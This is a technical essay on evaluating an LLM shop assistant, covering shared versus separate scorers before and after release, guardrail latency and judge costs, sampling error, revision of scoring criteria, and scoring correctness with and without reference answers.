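Even with complete records, reusing a scorer only shows that the team followed the same procedure. Whether the scores are comparable also depends on how often the scorer is wrong in each setting. Suppose 10% of the shop's replies are wrong both on the test set and on live traffic, and a judge wrongly flags 5% of the good replies in both. On the test set, the judge has reference answers and catches 80% of the wrong replies, so 87.5% of all replies pass. On live traffic, it has only the help page that the assistant retrieved and catches 40% of the wrong replies, so 91.5% pass. The live pass rate is four points higher, although the assistant is wrong equally often in both settings.

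This only slightly weakens the arguments about diverging copies and new test cases, which depend only on the rule being the same. It matters more for comparing the release score with the live score, because that comparison also requires similar evidence and a similar mix of questions. An eight-point change after release is a good reason to read some conversations, but it doesn't measure how much worse the assistant has become.

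Reusing the scorer is most valuable when the team compares two versions of the assistant on the same questions. LangChain recommends "backtesting", in which a team runs a new version on questions from its production logs and compares the results with those from production. Neither set of replies has reference answers, and one fixed version of the judge can score both. The shop would also have to reuse the stored order lookups, because a new lookup might show that a kettle delivered six days before the customer wrote had now been delivered 40 days ago, which would change the right answer.

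## The case for different checks before and after release

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating AI products, recommend different checks before and after release because the checks serve different purposes. They write on hamel.dev that tests before release protect against known regressions, while monitoring finds failures in live traffic and estimates how often they occur. An earlier version of this advice, hamel.dev's *How are evaluations used differently in CI/CD vs. monitoring production?* (2025), instead named the test data as the most important difference, but its recommendations were nearly the same.

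Before release, checks run in continuous integration (CI), which automatically tests the application whenever a developer changes the code. A team may run these tests many times a day, so hamel.dev recommends a small, carefully chosen set, often of 100 or more examples, and favors code-based checks over LLM judges. Live traces usually lack reference answers, so for those it recommends scoring a sample in the background and relying more on judges.

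Langfuse distinguishes the two settings by how the team uses the score, comparing a new version with the current one offline and watching a trend online. Suppose the shop changes its search so that questions about electronics find the right page. Before release, it can run the old and new searches on the same 100 questions and read every reply that changed. After release, it may see only that 91% of replies passed on Monday and 86% on Thursday. The new search could have caused the drop, but so could a headphone sale that brought in harder questions.

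Husain and Shankar would still run some judges before release. They suggest deciding how often to run each check by its cost, whether it still catches anything, and how much the error it looks for would hurt the business. In one of their examples, an expensive judge checks whether a legal assistant discloses confidential information. Every test case passes, but they would still run the judge before each release because a leak would be so serious. If a judge of general answer quality passed everything, they would run it perhaps every two weeks, or retire it.

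Their advice reflects three constraints on a scorer: the information it has, the time it can take and the cost of running it.

### What a prepared test case makes possible

Langfuse gives the example of a tool that extracts the vendor, total and due date from invoices. If someone has stored the correct values for each test invoice, code can check whether the output matches them exactly. A new invoice has no stored values, so an LLM judge has to read the document and decide whether each extracted value appears in it. This requires a model call, and the verdict can differ between runs.

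The shop can prepare its test cases in a similar way. For the headphones question, it can store the name of the electronics page and have code check that the assistant retrieved it. Nobody has recorded the right page for a live question, so code can't make this check, but a judge can still compare the reply with whatever page the assistant retrieved.

Code also suits tests that must all pass before a release. Chrome for Developers' *Run evaluations* recommends running rule-based checks on every code merge, with 10 to 30 fixed inputs and a target pass rate of 100%. A judge would make that target hard to meet. If it had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each good reply, 45% of runs on 30 good replies would include at least one false failure. Developers would soon start rerunning the tests until they passed.

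### Scoring a reply before the customer sees it

Time matters most for guardrails, so the shop may need a faster scorer for its refund rule. A guardrail could look for "refund" or "money back" in any reply the assistant wrote before looking up the order. It would catch "You'll have your money back by Friday", but also "If the order qualifies, we can refund it", which the rule allows. The judge described earlier can tell these replies apart, but it might take several seconds. The shop could use the word check to trigger an order lookup before the reply goes out, and run the judge afterwards to count broken promises.

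Mistakes also do more harm in a guardrail than in a background judge. If a guardrail wrongly blocks 1% of good replies and the assistant sends a million replies a day, customers lose nearly 10,000 good replies a day. A background judge with the same error rate would only add those replies to a review queue. According to hamel.dev, teams treat a guardrail's false positives as production bugs and would almost never use a slow or non-deterministic judge to block replies.

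A language model can sometimes be fast enough to check live requests and responses. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at Uber that checks whether they fit an agent's intended purpose. Uber wanted 90% of model calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't consistently meet that target, partly because of network delays, so Uber runs a smaller model on its own servers. The model writes a single token, allow or block, and the servers reuse stored computation for the instructions, which make up about 93% of the input.

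The time limit also affected accuracy. The model Uber chose let through 15% of adversarial test requests and had a median time of 95 milliseconds. Another candidate let through only 7%, but its median time was 150 milliseconds. The fastest candidate took 81 milliseconds but approved only 49–67% of legitimate requests, compared with at least 99% for the chosen model.

Uber uses a stronger judge to label production examples later, when there is more time. The judge receives the same description of what the agent may do as the guardrail, but doesn't see the guardrail's decision. An independent review then settles disagreements between the two and checks a sample of the cases where they agree. Both scorers apply the same criterion, and the slower judge helps find the guardrail's mistakes.

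The delay also depends on when the guardrail runs. *SentGuard* (2026), a paper on a guardrail that checks replies sentence by sentence, gives formulas for three arrangements. In the table, D is the time for one check, M is the number of pieces in the reply, and t is the time the model takes to write one piece. The figures use the paper's average reply of 160 tokens in 16 pieces and an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, so t is 0.1 seconds.

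| When the check runs | Added delay | With a 36 ms check | With a 2-second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after the whole reply | D | 36 ms | 2 s |
| After each piece, while writing stops | M × D | 576 ms | 32 s |
| After each piece, while writing continues | (M − 1) × max(0, D − t) + D | 36 ms | 30.5 s |

If the model keeps generating text during the checks, a 36-millisecond check delays the reply only once, after the last piece, because each earlier check finishes before the next piece is ready. A two-second judge falls further behind with every piece. Checking once at the end avoids this backlog, but the customer sees nothing until the whole reply is finished and checked.

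Newer models may narrow the gap between guardrails and judges. Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in early access in September 2026, returns labels and probabilities instead of text. It typically takes 70 to 500 milliseconds, according to TypeSafe figures reported in *Jev offers a cheaper way to make AI decisions* (Witteveen, 2026). The fastest of those times would meet Uber's target, but the slowest would miss it by a wide margin.

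### What a judge costs

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) gives a price of $0.00156 per call. At that price, judging a million replies a day on one criterion costs $1,560 a day, or about $570,000 a year. Judging a 5% sample costs $78 a day. The table also shows the margin of error for a 90% pass rate, which is how far the rate in a random sample is likely to be from the rate for all replies.

| Replies scored | Cost | Margin of error (95% confidence) |
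|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $1,560 | None from sampling |
| 50,000 | $78 | ±0.3 points |
| 5,000 | $7.80 | ±0.8 points |
| 100 | $0.16 | ±6 points |

The usual formula for the margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of replies. For 100 replies at 90%, this is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or about 0.06. Quadrupling the number of replies halves the margin, so extra replies soon add little precision. A team that only wants to know the pass rate gains almost nothing by paying $1,560 instead of $78. A team might still score every reply to find bad ones, especially rare and harmful ones that a sample would probably miss.

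These costs vary widely between judges. Li's price assumes about 600 tokens of input and 30 of output, and a long trace would cost more. Langfuse gives one to ten cents per assessment as typical, which would come to $10,000 to $100,000 for a million replies. Willison (2026) reports in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so a million inputs of 600 tokens would cost about $25. A team would still have to check such a model against human labels, as hamel.dev advises for any classifier, but could afford to score every live reply at that price.

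The table also weakens the argument that judges cost too much to use in CI. Running one judge on 100 test cases costs 16 cents, and 50 runs a day cost $7.80, excluding the cost of running the assistant. People's time is probably the larger expense. By hamel.dev's estimate, a judge needs at least 100 labeled examples and weekly maintenance, which is a good reason not to build one for a failure that a few lines of code can detect.

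### Why one alert threshold can't serve both

Suppose the shop sets a threshold of 88% for both its test set and its live traffic, and 90% of replies pass in each. hamel.dev advises investigating live traffic when the lower end of the confidence interval falls below the threshold. With 5,000 sampled traces, the interval runs from about 89% to 91%, so the team would not investigate. If the team applied the same rule to 100 test cases, the interval would start at about 84%, and the team would have to investigate.

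If the team ignores the interval and compares only the pass rate with the 88% threshold, an assistant with a true pass rate of 90% will still fall below it on about one in five random sets of 100 cases, but almost never on a sample of 5,000. Lowering the threshold to 84% would cut false alarms on the small set to about one in 50, but the live pass rate could then fall from 90% to 85% without an alert on most days. For an assistant that sends a million replies a day, that drop would mean 50,000 more bad ones.

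The usual formula can mislead on small test sets. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the formula's interval shrinks towards zero width as the pass rate approaches 0% or 100%. If all 100 test cases pass, the formula gives a margin of zero, as if the assistant could never fail. For pass/fail scores, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 96% to 100%.

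Even these calculations assume that the cases are drawn at random, but a team picks its test cases deliberately. hamel.dev suggests that a 70% pass rate can be a sign of a useful test set, whereas on live traffic it would mean that three in ten replies failed. Before a release, it is more useful to check which cases changed. If the new version fixes two cases and breaks five, the team can read all seven, and a single reply that invents a refund may be enough to stop the release.

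Another problem with live alerts is that the team checks them repeatedly. Li ran a standard statistical test at the 5% level after every new observation of a judge's scores. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. An alert therefore needs a rule that accounts for repeated checks, while a release test can use a simpler rule because it runs a fixed set and then stops.

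### A shared core with extra checks

Supporters of shared scorers can accept nearly all of this. LangChain recommends using scorers that need no reference answer on both test sets and live traffic, for consistency, and adding scorers with reference answers offline to check correctness more precisely. Commey similarly notes that the same code can check format and citations in the test suite and on production outputs. Even Langfuse, which distinguishes comparing versions from watching a trend, says that a team can measure the same metric in development and in production.

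The shop could run its refund judge on both the test set and a sample of live replies, but check that the assistant retrieved the right page only on the test set, where the shop knows which page is right. It could also add a guardrail that catches other customers' addresses. This is compatible with Husain and Shankar's advice that code checks and judges can run over the same test examples. Labor costs even favor sharing the judge, because once the team has built and validated it for live traffic, running it before a release costs only a few cents more.

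The remaining disagreement is mostly about defaults. Databricks advises carrying the scorers from development into production, and a team that follows this advice will tend to build judges early. Husain and Shankar advise looking for failures first and writing a judge only for those that persist and that code can't detect. None of these sources compares teams that work in the two ways, so the choice rests on arguments about cost and reliability. For the shop, a sensible compromise is to let only code checks block a release automatically and to have someone read the outputs the judge marked as failures before deciding whether to ship.

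## The case for revising the criteria as outputs are seen

Reading outputs can change the reader's mind about what counts as a failure. Suppose the shop's judge checks in October whether each reply gives the right return window, and 92% of replies pass. In November a reviewer reads 50 live replies and notices that the assistant rarely mentions the $5 fee for returning an item that works. The reviewer adds a requirement that replies mention the fee whenever it applies. The October figure is still correct, but the shop can't tell from it how many of those replies meet the revised criteria.

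In 2024, Shankar and colleagues gave the name "criteria drift" to the idea that people can't finish writing a criterion until they have seen outputs. The idea came out of a small user study of their tool, EvalGen. If it is right, a team can't write a scorer once and use it unchanged on both the test set and live traffic.

### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

EvalGen uses GPT-4 to suggest criteria in plain language from the application's prompt, and the developer can edit, delete or add to them. GPT-4 then writes candidate checks while the developer marks outputs good or bad. EvalGen chooses among the checks by the share of bad outputs they fail (coverage) and the share of good outputs they fail (false failure rate). A "report card" shows how well the chosen checks match the developer's grades.

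Shankar and colleagues first tested the selection method on 100 product descriptions they had graded themselves. EvalGen's checks, based on four criteria that a person had chosen, caught 73% of the bad descriptions, while an earlier automatic tool's nine checks caught 49%. Each set also failed 39% of the good descriptions.

Nine practitioners who had built LLM products took part in the user study. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The sample application used GPT-3.5 Turbo to identify up to three well-known people or things in each of 100 tweets and describe them. Its prompt ruled out hashtags. Most participants began with GPT-4's suggested criteria, but two graded some outputs first.

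Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they met a new kind of bad output, but doing so would have meant finishing the round and restarting EvalGen. The same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them at first failed any response that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the responses varied, they decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some responses removed only the hashtag symbol, turning "#Nike" into "Nike", and was no longer sure what the hashtag rule meant. One person twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so EvalGen was choosing checks partly by a standard that this person no longer held.

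Participants also disagreed about whether the checks matched their grades. On a scale from 1 to 7, their answers ranged from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

Shankar and colleagues argue that people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to find their criteria. They doubt that more time would solve this, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. The study is weak evidence that more time wouldn't help, since participants had less than an hour on a task that most of them had not chosen, and none of them deployed anything. A returns manager with ten years' experience might revise their criteria less than someone who first thinks about hashtags ten minutes into a session.

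### How far criteria move in practice

Interviews suggest that the pattern is common. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build LLM products, 14 of whom described drawing their criteria from user feedback, their own observations or talks with experts. One kept a list of what they liked and disliked in generated stories and turned it into criteria. Another said they didn't know what good looked like before release.

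The five practitioners in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2025) also kept finding cases that nobody had planned for once people used the product. Lee and Kahng built a tool for developing the test set and the application's instructions together. In a controlled study, 16 people wrote more specific instructions and built larger test sets with this tool than with a simpler one. The tool is for writing the application's prompt rather than a judge's, but both prompts state the same policy.

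*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller changes from a longer observation. A researcher spent 12 weeks with a university team that was building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. In three workshops, pairs of teaching experts revised draft criteria, compared the chatbot's answers with a judge's scores and then tried the chatbot themselves. When they disagreed with a score, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scale or added context, but they never restructured the criteria. Szymanski and colleagues say this was partly because the experts couldn't rerun the judge to see what an edit did.

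People can also grade the same output differently without having changed their criteria. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) is, despite its title, better evidence of this inconsistency than of drift. In the study, 63 researchers rated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. One idea, written by people, appeared unchanged in both rounds. Its average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could easily be chance, and the weight that raters gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change significantly. Individual scores were much less steady, and one person's two scores had to differ by more than about 4.4 points before the difference was clearly more than noise.

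Raters' inconsistency between rounds is still a problem for a scorer fitted to one round of grades. Zhang and colleagues tuned an automatic evaluator to the first round and used it to choose AI-generated ideas for the second. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set. After subtracting each rater's change in score on an idea graded in both rounds, the gain became a loss of 0.16 points (confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

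At the shop, a reviewer who fails a reply in November after passing a similar one in October may have a new criterion or may just be grading more strictly that day. The fee requirement is easy to identify as a new criterion because the reviewer can write it down. If reviewers can't say what changed, the team should have them regrade some old replies before editing the judge.

### A fixed judge under changing traffic

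Even if the criterion and the judge stay the same, the scores can become less accurate when customers start asking different questions. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 95% of questions about ordinary returns but only 70% of those about gift returns, where someone other than the buyer returns the item. If gift returns make up 5% of questions in October, the judge agrees with people about 94% of the time. If they make up 40% in January, agreement falls to 85%.

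*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from a Dresden university and a company in the German retailer Otto Group, defines judge drift as a fixed judge model agreeing less with the intended human evaluation policy as the stream of cases changes.

The proposed remedy is a loop that keeps revising the judge's prompt. The system stores every input, score and piece of human feedback. A "controller" uses this history to determine when to revise the prompt. A "dispatcher" then chooses one or more revision methods, and a "sample selector" picks the past cases those methods can use. An "optimizer" writes and tests a new prompt, or keeps the old one if it finds nothing better. One optimizer has a stronger model write twelve new scoring rubrics and tests them against the current prompt on a small batch. Another keeps the instructions unchanged and searches for the best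 set of graded examples to add.

*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy* (Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues, 2026) took its test data from FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English conversations with shopping chatbots. People rated the responses from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization, with 5 meaning no problem for bias and toxicity. In the English data the paper used, three people rated each response. Toxicity ratings were mostly 4 or 5, while bias ratings centered on 3 and personalization ratings clustered at 2 and 3. A judge that gave every response a 4 for toxicity would look accurate as long as abusive replies were rare.

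Kleinkop and colleagues tested two judge models, GPT-5.4-nano and a compressed version of Google's Gemma 4, and used the larger GPT-5.4 to help revise prompts. In each run, they gave a judge 500 responses in order and supplied the average human rating after each one. The loop could revise the prompt after responses 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After response 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-rated responses.

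The error is the mean absolute error, the average gap between the judge's score and the human rating, in points on the five-point scale. The table gives median errors for four of the twelve combinations of judge and method, on one of three kinds of stream.

| Judge and revision method | Before the shift (164–214) | Right after it (215–265) | After the next revision (266–417) | At the end (418–500) |
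|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, new rubrics | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT, rewritten prompt, then examples | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma, added rules and examples | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemma, examples only | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

By the end, all twelve combinations again beat a judge that kept its first prompt, though most had a smaller advantage than before the shift. The paper's percentages imply that the unrevised GPT judge's error in these streams fell from about 0.8 before the shift to about 0.6 right after it. The judge with new rubrics became less accurate, and for a while it did worse than the unrevised judge.

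The same method failed badly in a second kind of stream. Its error rose from 0.36 to 1.10 after the shift and to 1.33 after the next scheduled revision, about twice that of the unrevised judge. The error fell to 0.44 only at the end. Kleinkop and colleagues think the rubrics may have become too specialized to the earlier responses, but they didn't establish the cause.

The unrevised GPT judge clearly got worse only in the third kind of stream, where its error rose from about 0.5 to about 0.75. This fits the paper's definition of judge drift. Revision helped, as the six GPT setups with revision had errors between a sixth and a third lower than the unrevised judge's right after the shift.

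The timing of revisions also mattered. On the first kind of stream, the new-rubrics method had an overall error of 0.47 when a rise in recent errors triggered revisions, compared with 0.53 when revisions followed a fixed schedule. But the error-triggered setting also revised the prompt most often, and revisions can use many tokens. One of the best setups for Gemma used about 18.7 million tokens in an earlier test.

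The loop also had better feedback than any shop would, because it immediately received the average of several people's ratings for every response. A shop with that much feedback would hardly need a judge. Real feedback might be a few thumbs-down clicks, some from customers who dislike the returns policy rather than the reply. Kleinkop and colleagues acknowledge this and don't consider the method ready for production. They used a single benchmark and three repetitions per condition. The paper includes a judge prompt only for bias and gives one combined error for each setup, so it doesn't show whether judges of toxicity or personalization would recover equally well.

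The human ratings also stayed fixed throughout, so the experiment tested only changing traffic. EvalGen's users changed their standard while the outputs stayed the same. In a live product, the traffic and the human standard can both change at the same time.

### What revision costs

The most obvious drawback of revising the criteria is that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. To imitate an unannounced change in scoring, Li kept the same judge model but told it to save the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Someone who saw only the scores could easily think the product had got worse.

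It is hard to predict how much an edit to the criteria will change the scores. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people with experience of LLM evaluators refined a scoring prompt by chat, and the system rescored every record after each change. One person wanted a local correction but found that all the scores had changed, while another expected a broad effect and saw very few change. Shankar also worked on EvalGen, so the study isn't independent support for criteria drift.

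The edit may not even affect the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how judges use rubrics, reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations without changing the responses. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did so for only 16.8% of the pairs with responses from Gemma and 32.2% of those with responses from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty despite a manual check, but that probably doesn't explain a gap this large. The shop could therefore add the fee to its judge prompt, see the pass rate barely change and wrongly conclude that the assistant already mentions the fee.

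More detailed instructions don't reliably solve this. Janusko and colleagues gave four small open models the full guideline the human raters had used. All four then agreed more with people on toxicity, but results for bias and personalization were mixed.

Revision can also fit the judge too closely to recent complaints. After a week of angry messages about the fee, the team might add three rules about fees and test the new prompt only on those messages. They would not find out whether the judge still catches wrong return windows. Every test of a new prompt should include some randomly chosen older replies, and the new-rubrics results above are a good reason to require them.

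The hardest drawback to notice is that people may change a criterion to fit what the product already does. The two EvalGen participants who changed their rule from "all" proper nouns to "most" may have realized that it was too strict, or they may have lowered it to match what GPT-3.5 could do. At the shop, a reviewer who has read 50 replies saying that "a fee may apply" could start to accept that wording, even though it doesn't tell customers that they will pay $5.

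One safeguard is to record, for each change, a reason that would hold regardless of the assistant's outputs. For example, a team could cite customer complaints about unexpected charges, but not the fact that most replies leave out the amount. One interviewee in the study by van der Maden and colleagues wanted a portfolio of records explaining why a team had chosen each measure, mainly to avoid repeating the work. The same records would show whether a team keeps loosening its criteria just before a release.

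### Scoring the same replies under both versions

A team can revise a criterion and still track its scores over time if it treats the revision as a new version and scores some stored replies under both versions. The shop saves a random sample of 400 replies each month. In November it labels the old criterion version 1 and the revised one, which includes the fee, version 2. It then runs both judges on the October and November samples.

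| Random sample | Version 1: right return window | Version 2: right window, and the fee where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| October, 400 replies | 368 pass (92%) | 300 pass (75%) |
| November, 400 replies | 376 pass (94%) | 336 pass (84%) |

The table shows that the assistant probably improved from October to November. Under version 2 of the criterion, its pass rate rose nine points, from 75% to 84%. Without the extra scoring, the shop's chart would show an eight-point fall, from 92% to 84%, because the October replies would be scored only under the earlier criterion, which gives them a pass rate 17 points higher.

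The nine-point rise under version 2 is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error is about 5.6 points. Under version 1 the margin is about 3.5 points, so the two-point rise there could be chance. The margin of error for a difference between two random samples is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and n₁ and n₂ the sample sizes. The shop should plot the two versions as separate, unconnected lines.

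In October, 68 replies passed version 1 and failed version 2. Someone should read a few dozen of them to confirm that the fee applied and was missing, and some of the 300 that passed to check that the judge applied the new requirement. No reply should fail version 1 and pass version 2, because version 2 only adds a condition. If a dozen do, the judge is inconsistent and the 17-point figure is less exact than it looks.

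Scoring 400 replies a second time costs 62 cents at the $0.00156 per call used earlier, so the shop can easily afford to run both versions for two or three months before it retires the old one. On MLflow, old traces keep their old scores, so the shop has to arrange this itself. The stored replies must also include the evidence that version 2 needs, such as whether the item was faulty. Comparing the two versions' scores separates the effect of a new criterion from a change in the assistant or its traffic, but detecting a change in the judge model requires an anchor set with fixed human labels.

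Scoring old replies under a new criterion makes sense only if the new rule already applied when the assistant wrote them. If the shop introduced the fee on November 1, the October replies correctly omitted it, and the 75% would be meaningless. In that case, the shop should start version 2 on that date and mark the policy change on the chart.

The test set, including its reference answers, needs the same revision. The shop should also score the current assistant's test outputs under version 2 before it applies the old release threshold. If the assistant passes 96% of test cases under version 1 but 80% under version 2, a 95% threshold would block a new release that passes 90% under version 2, even though it is better than the one customers are using.

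## Scoring correctness with and without a reference answer

Even if the shop never changes a criterion, its scorer may be unable to apply it to live traffic, because the scorer doesn't have the right answer. How much this matters depends on what the team means by "accuracy", which often covers four properties. A reply is correct if it agrees with the facts, which on a test set usually means agreeing with the reference answer. It is grounded if the retrieved documents support it, and relevant if it addresses the question. The fourth property, task completion, applies to agents, which are LLM applications that act through tools. An agent completes a task if it does what the user asked within the business's rules.

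| Property | What the scorer needs | Can it run on live traffic? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The right answer, or a record that determines it | Only if code can look up the answer or someone supplies it later |
| Groundedness | The reply and the retrieved documents | Yes |
| Relevance | The question and the reply | Yes |
| Task completion | The request, the tool calls and the resulting state of the system | Partly, since the intended result is often unknown |

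### Exact match and required facts

The simplest correctness scorer tests whether the output and the reference answer are the same string. This works for an order number or a category label, but it rejects almost any correct answer written as a sentence. A keyword check is looser but also easy to get wrong. In one of Microsoft Azure's examples, the question is "What is 2+2?" and the reply must contain "4", "four" and "equals". The test case's own expected response, "2+2 equals 4.", would fail because it doesn't contain "four". It is just as easy to accept a wrong answer. If the shop's check requires "14", the reply "Your headphones arrived on May 14, so you have ten days left" passes.

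A judge can compare meanings instead. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) describes the Answer Accuracy scorer in Ragas, an open-source evaluation library. It prompts the judge twice, swapping the order of the answer and the reference, and each time the judge returns 0, 2 or 4 for no, partial or exact alignment. The scorer divides both ratings by 4 and averages them, so ratings of 4 and 2 give 0.75, with no indication of which fact is missing.

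Given a list of required facts, the judge checks each one separately. For the headphones, the list might be "the window for electronics is 14 days" and "it is too late to return this item". *VADE* (2026) compared such a judge with two human reviewers on 60 answers to finance and law tasks. The judge and the reviewers agreed on 96.7% of 632 items but on only 81.7% of whole answers. An answer had to pass every item, and each answer had about ten, so one disputed item could change the result. The shop should therefore require only the facts a customer needs.

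### Splitting a reply into claims

Groundedness scorers often split the reply into claims that make sense on their own, then check each claim against the retrieved documents. The score is the share of claims that the documents support:

groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

Suppose the shop cut its return window for electronics from 30 days to 14 last spring but left the old page in its search index. The assistant retrieves that page and replies, "Your headphones arrived 20 days ago. You can return electronics within 30 days, so you have ten days left." The order lookup supports the first claim, the old page supports the second, and the third follows from the first two. The reply scores 3 out of 3 for groundedness, although it is wrong.

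Suppose the search finds only a page about delivery times, and the assistant replies that the headphones arrived 20 days ago, that electronics have a 14-day return window and that it is too late to return them. All of this is true, but the order lookup is the only source that supports any of it.

| | "30 days", from the outdated page | "14 days", with no supporting page |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 3/3 | 1/3 |
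| Correctness | Fail | Pass |
| Relevance | Pass | Pass |

The low groundedness score is still useful, because an assistant that guessed the rule this time may guess wrong next time. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a report on a question-answering challenge about the EU's AI Act, likewise scores the answer separately from its references. The shop needs another check for the outdated page. If each page has an identifier and the dates when it applied, code can flag any reply that relied on an expired page. It works on live traffic and needs no reference answer, but it won't find a page that someone forgot to mark as expired.

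The formula weights all claims equally, so a reply with nine correct details and one invented refund scores 90%. A team can instead fail any reply that has an unsupported claim about money or deadlines. It also has to decide how to score a reply that makes no claims, since the formula would divide by zero.

A scorer doesn't always need the whole source to check a claim. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested a language model judge given only the three source sentences nearest each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, but raised slightly more false alarms. The paper also tested a small entailment model, which only estimates whether one text follows from another. This model found about as many errors as the language model judge, with a quarter fewer false alarms, but was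 close to chance on summaries, which tend to paraphrase their source.

### Tool calls and the final database state

Suppose the customer asks the assistant to arrange the return. On the test set, the team can start with a copy of the shop's database in a known state, run the conversation and compare the database afterwards with the expected state. For the headphones, there should be no new return, so the assistant fails if it has created one, however well it explained the rules.

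Code can also check which tools the assistant called, with which arguments and in what sequence. Requiring one exact sequence is usually too strict, since an assistant that looks up the order twice can still reach the right result. It makes more sense to check only the steps that matter regardless of the result, such as confirming the customer's identity before changing an order.

On live traffic, nobody has stored the expected database state, and other customers and staff are changing the database at the same time. Code can still check rules that apply to every return. It could flag any return opened for electronics that arrived more than 14 days earlier, which would catch the mistake with the headphones. It would not detect that the assistant had returned a customer's kettle when they meant their toaster.

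### What judges miss without a reference answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well LLM judges grade answers to finance, math and reasoning questions with and without a reference answer. Experts graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of those models then judged the same responses with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with one written by a person. The table gives Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

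| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

Kappa depends on how many responses are correct, so figures are safer to compare within a row than between rows. On questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its verdicts were little better than chance unless it had a human reference. Using its own wrong answer as the reference didn't help, and *Do Before You Judge* (2025) also found that judges do worse with such a reference.

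Newer, stronger judges than GPT-4o have the same weakness. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) wrote 755 questions about solar-cell research and computed the answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems, which used the same small model but found information in different ways, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the answers under three conditions.

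| What the judge received | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy it reported | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% | 0.98 |
| Retrieved passages and any database queries | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% | 0.58 |
| Question and answer only | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% | 0.56 |

With the retrieved passages, the judge's overall accuracy estimate of 20.8% was nearly right, but only because its errors canceled out. Out of 1,000 answers, about 204 were correct. The judge rejected 68 of those and accepted 71 wrong ones. A team that checked only the average would think the judge was excellent, although it had misjudged 139 answers. The errors could also stop canceling out if the assistant improved or customers asked different questions.

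One of the six systems could query the database, and its mistakes were the hardest to detect. Without a reference answer, the judge accepted 46.6% of this system's wrong answers. When given the queries and their results, it caught errors such as a mean in place of a median, but still accepted 26.0% of them. When given the reference answer, it accepted 0.8%.

The shop's questions are mostly easier to check than those of Han and colleagues, who asked for figures such as medians across many studies. Eight retrieved passages could rarely settle those, whereas one current help page can settle a question about returns. In a closer comparison, Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured balanced accuracy on 1,100 claims, which is the average of the share of bad claims a judge flags and the share of good claims it passes. The best of three judges scored 0.587 without the source document, and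 the worst scored 0.775 with it, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more. In a separate test on questions with one right answer, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor a reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage arose because the correct answers in the test repeated it.

These results suggest that giving the judge the current returns policy, as well as the page the assistant retrieved, would help the shop more than paying for a larger model.

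### Physics answers, essays and plots

How much a reference helps also depends on the task. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on marking work that people had already marked. Rank correlation measures how closely the models' ordering of the work by quality matched people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The figures are for the average of the five models' marks, except those for plots.

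| Work | What the models received | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 771 university exam answers | No solution | 0.70 | 22% of the marks |
| 1,151 school and textbook answers | No solution | 0.85 | 13% |
| | Correct solution | 0.89 | 8% |
| | False solution | 0.77 | 32% |
| 55 sets of five short essays | No guidance | 0.09 | 13.4 points out of 100 |
| | Marking guidance | −0.04 | 12.9 points |
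| | Guidance and marked examples | 0.03 | 3.2 points |
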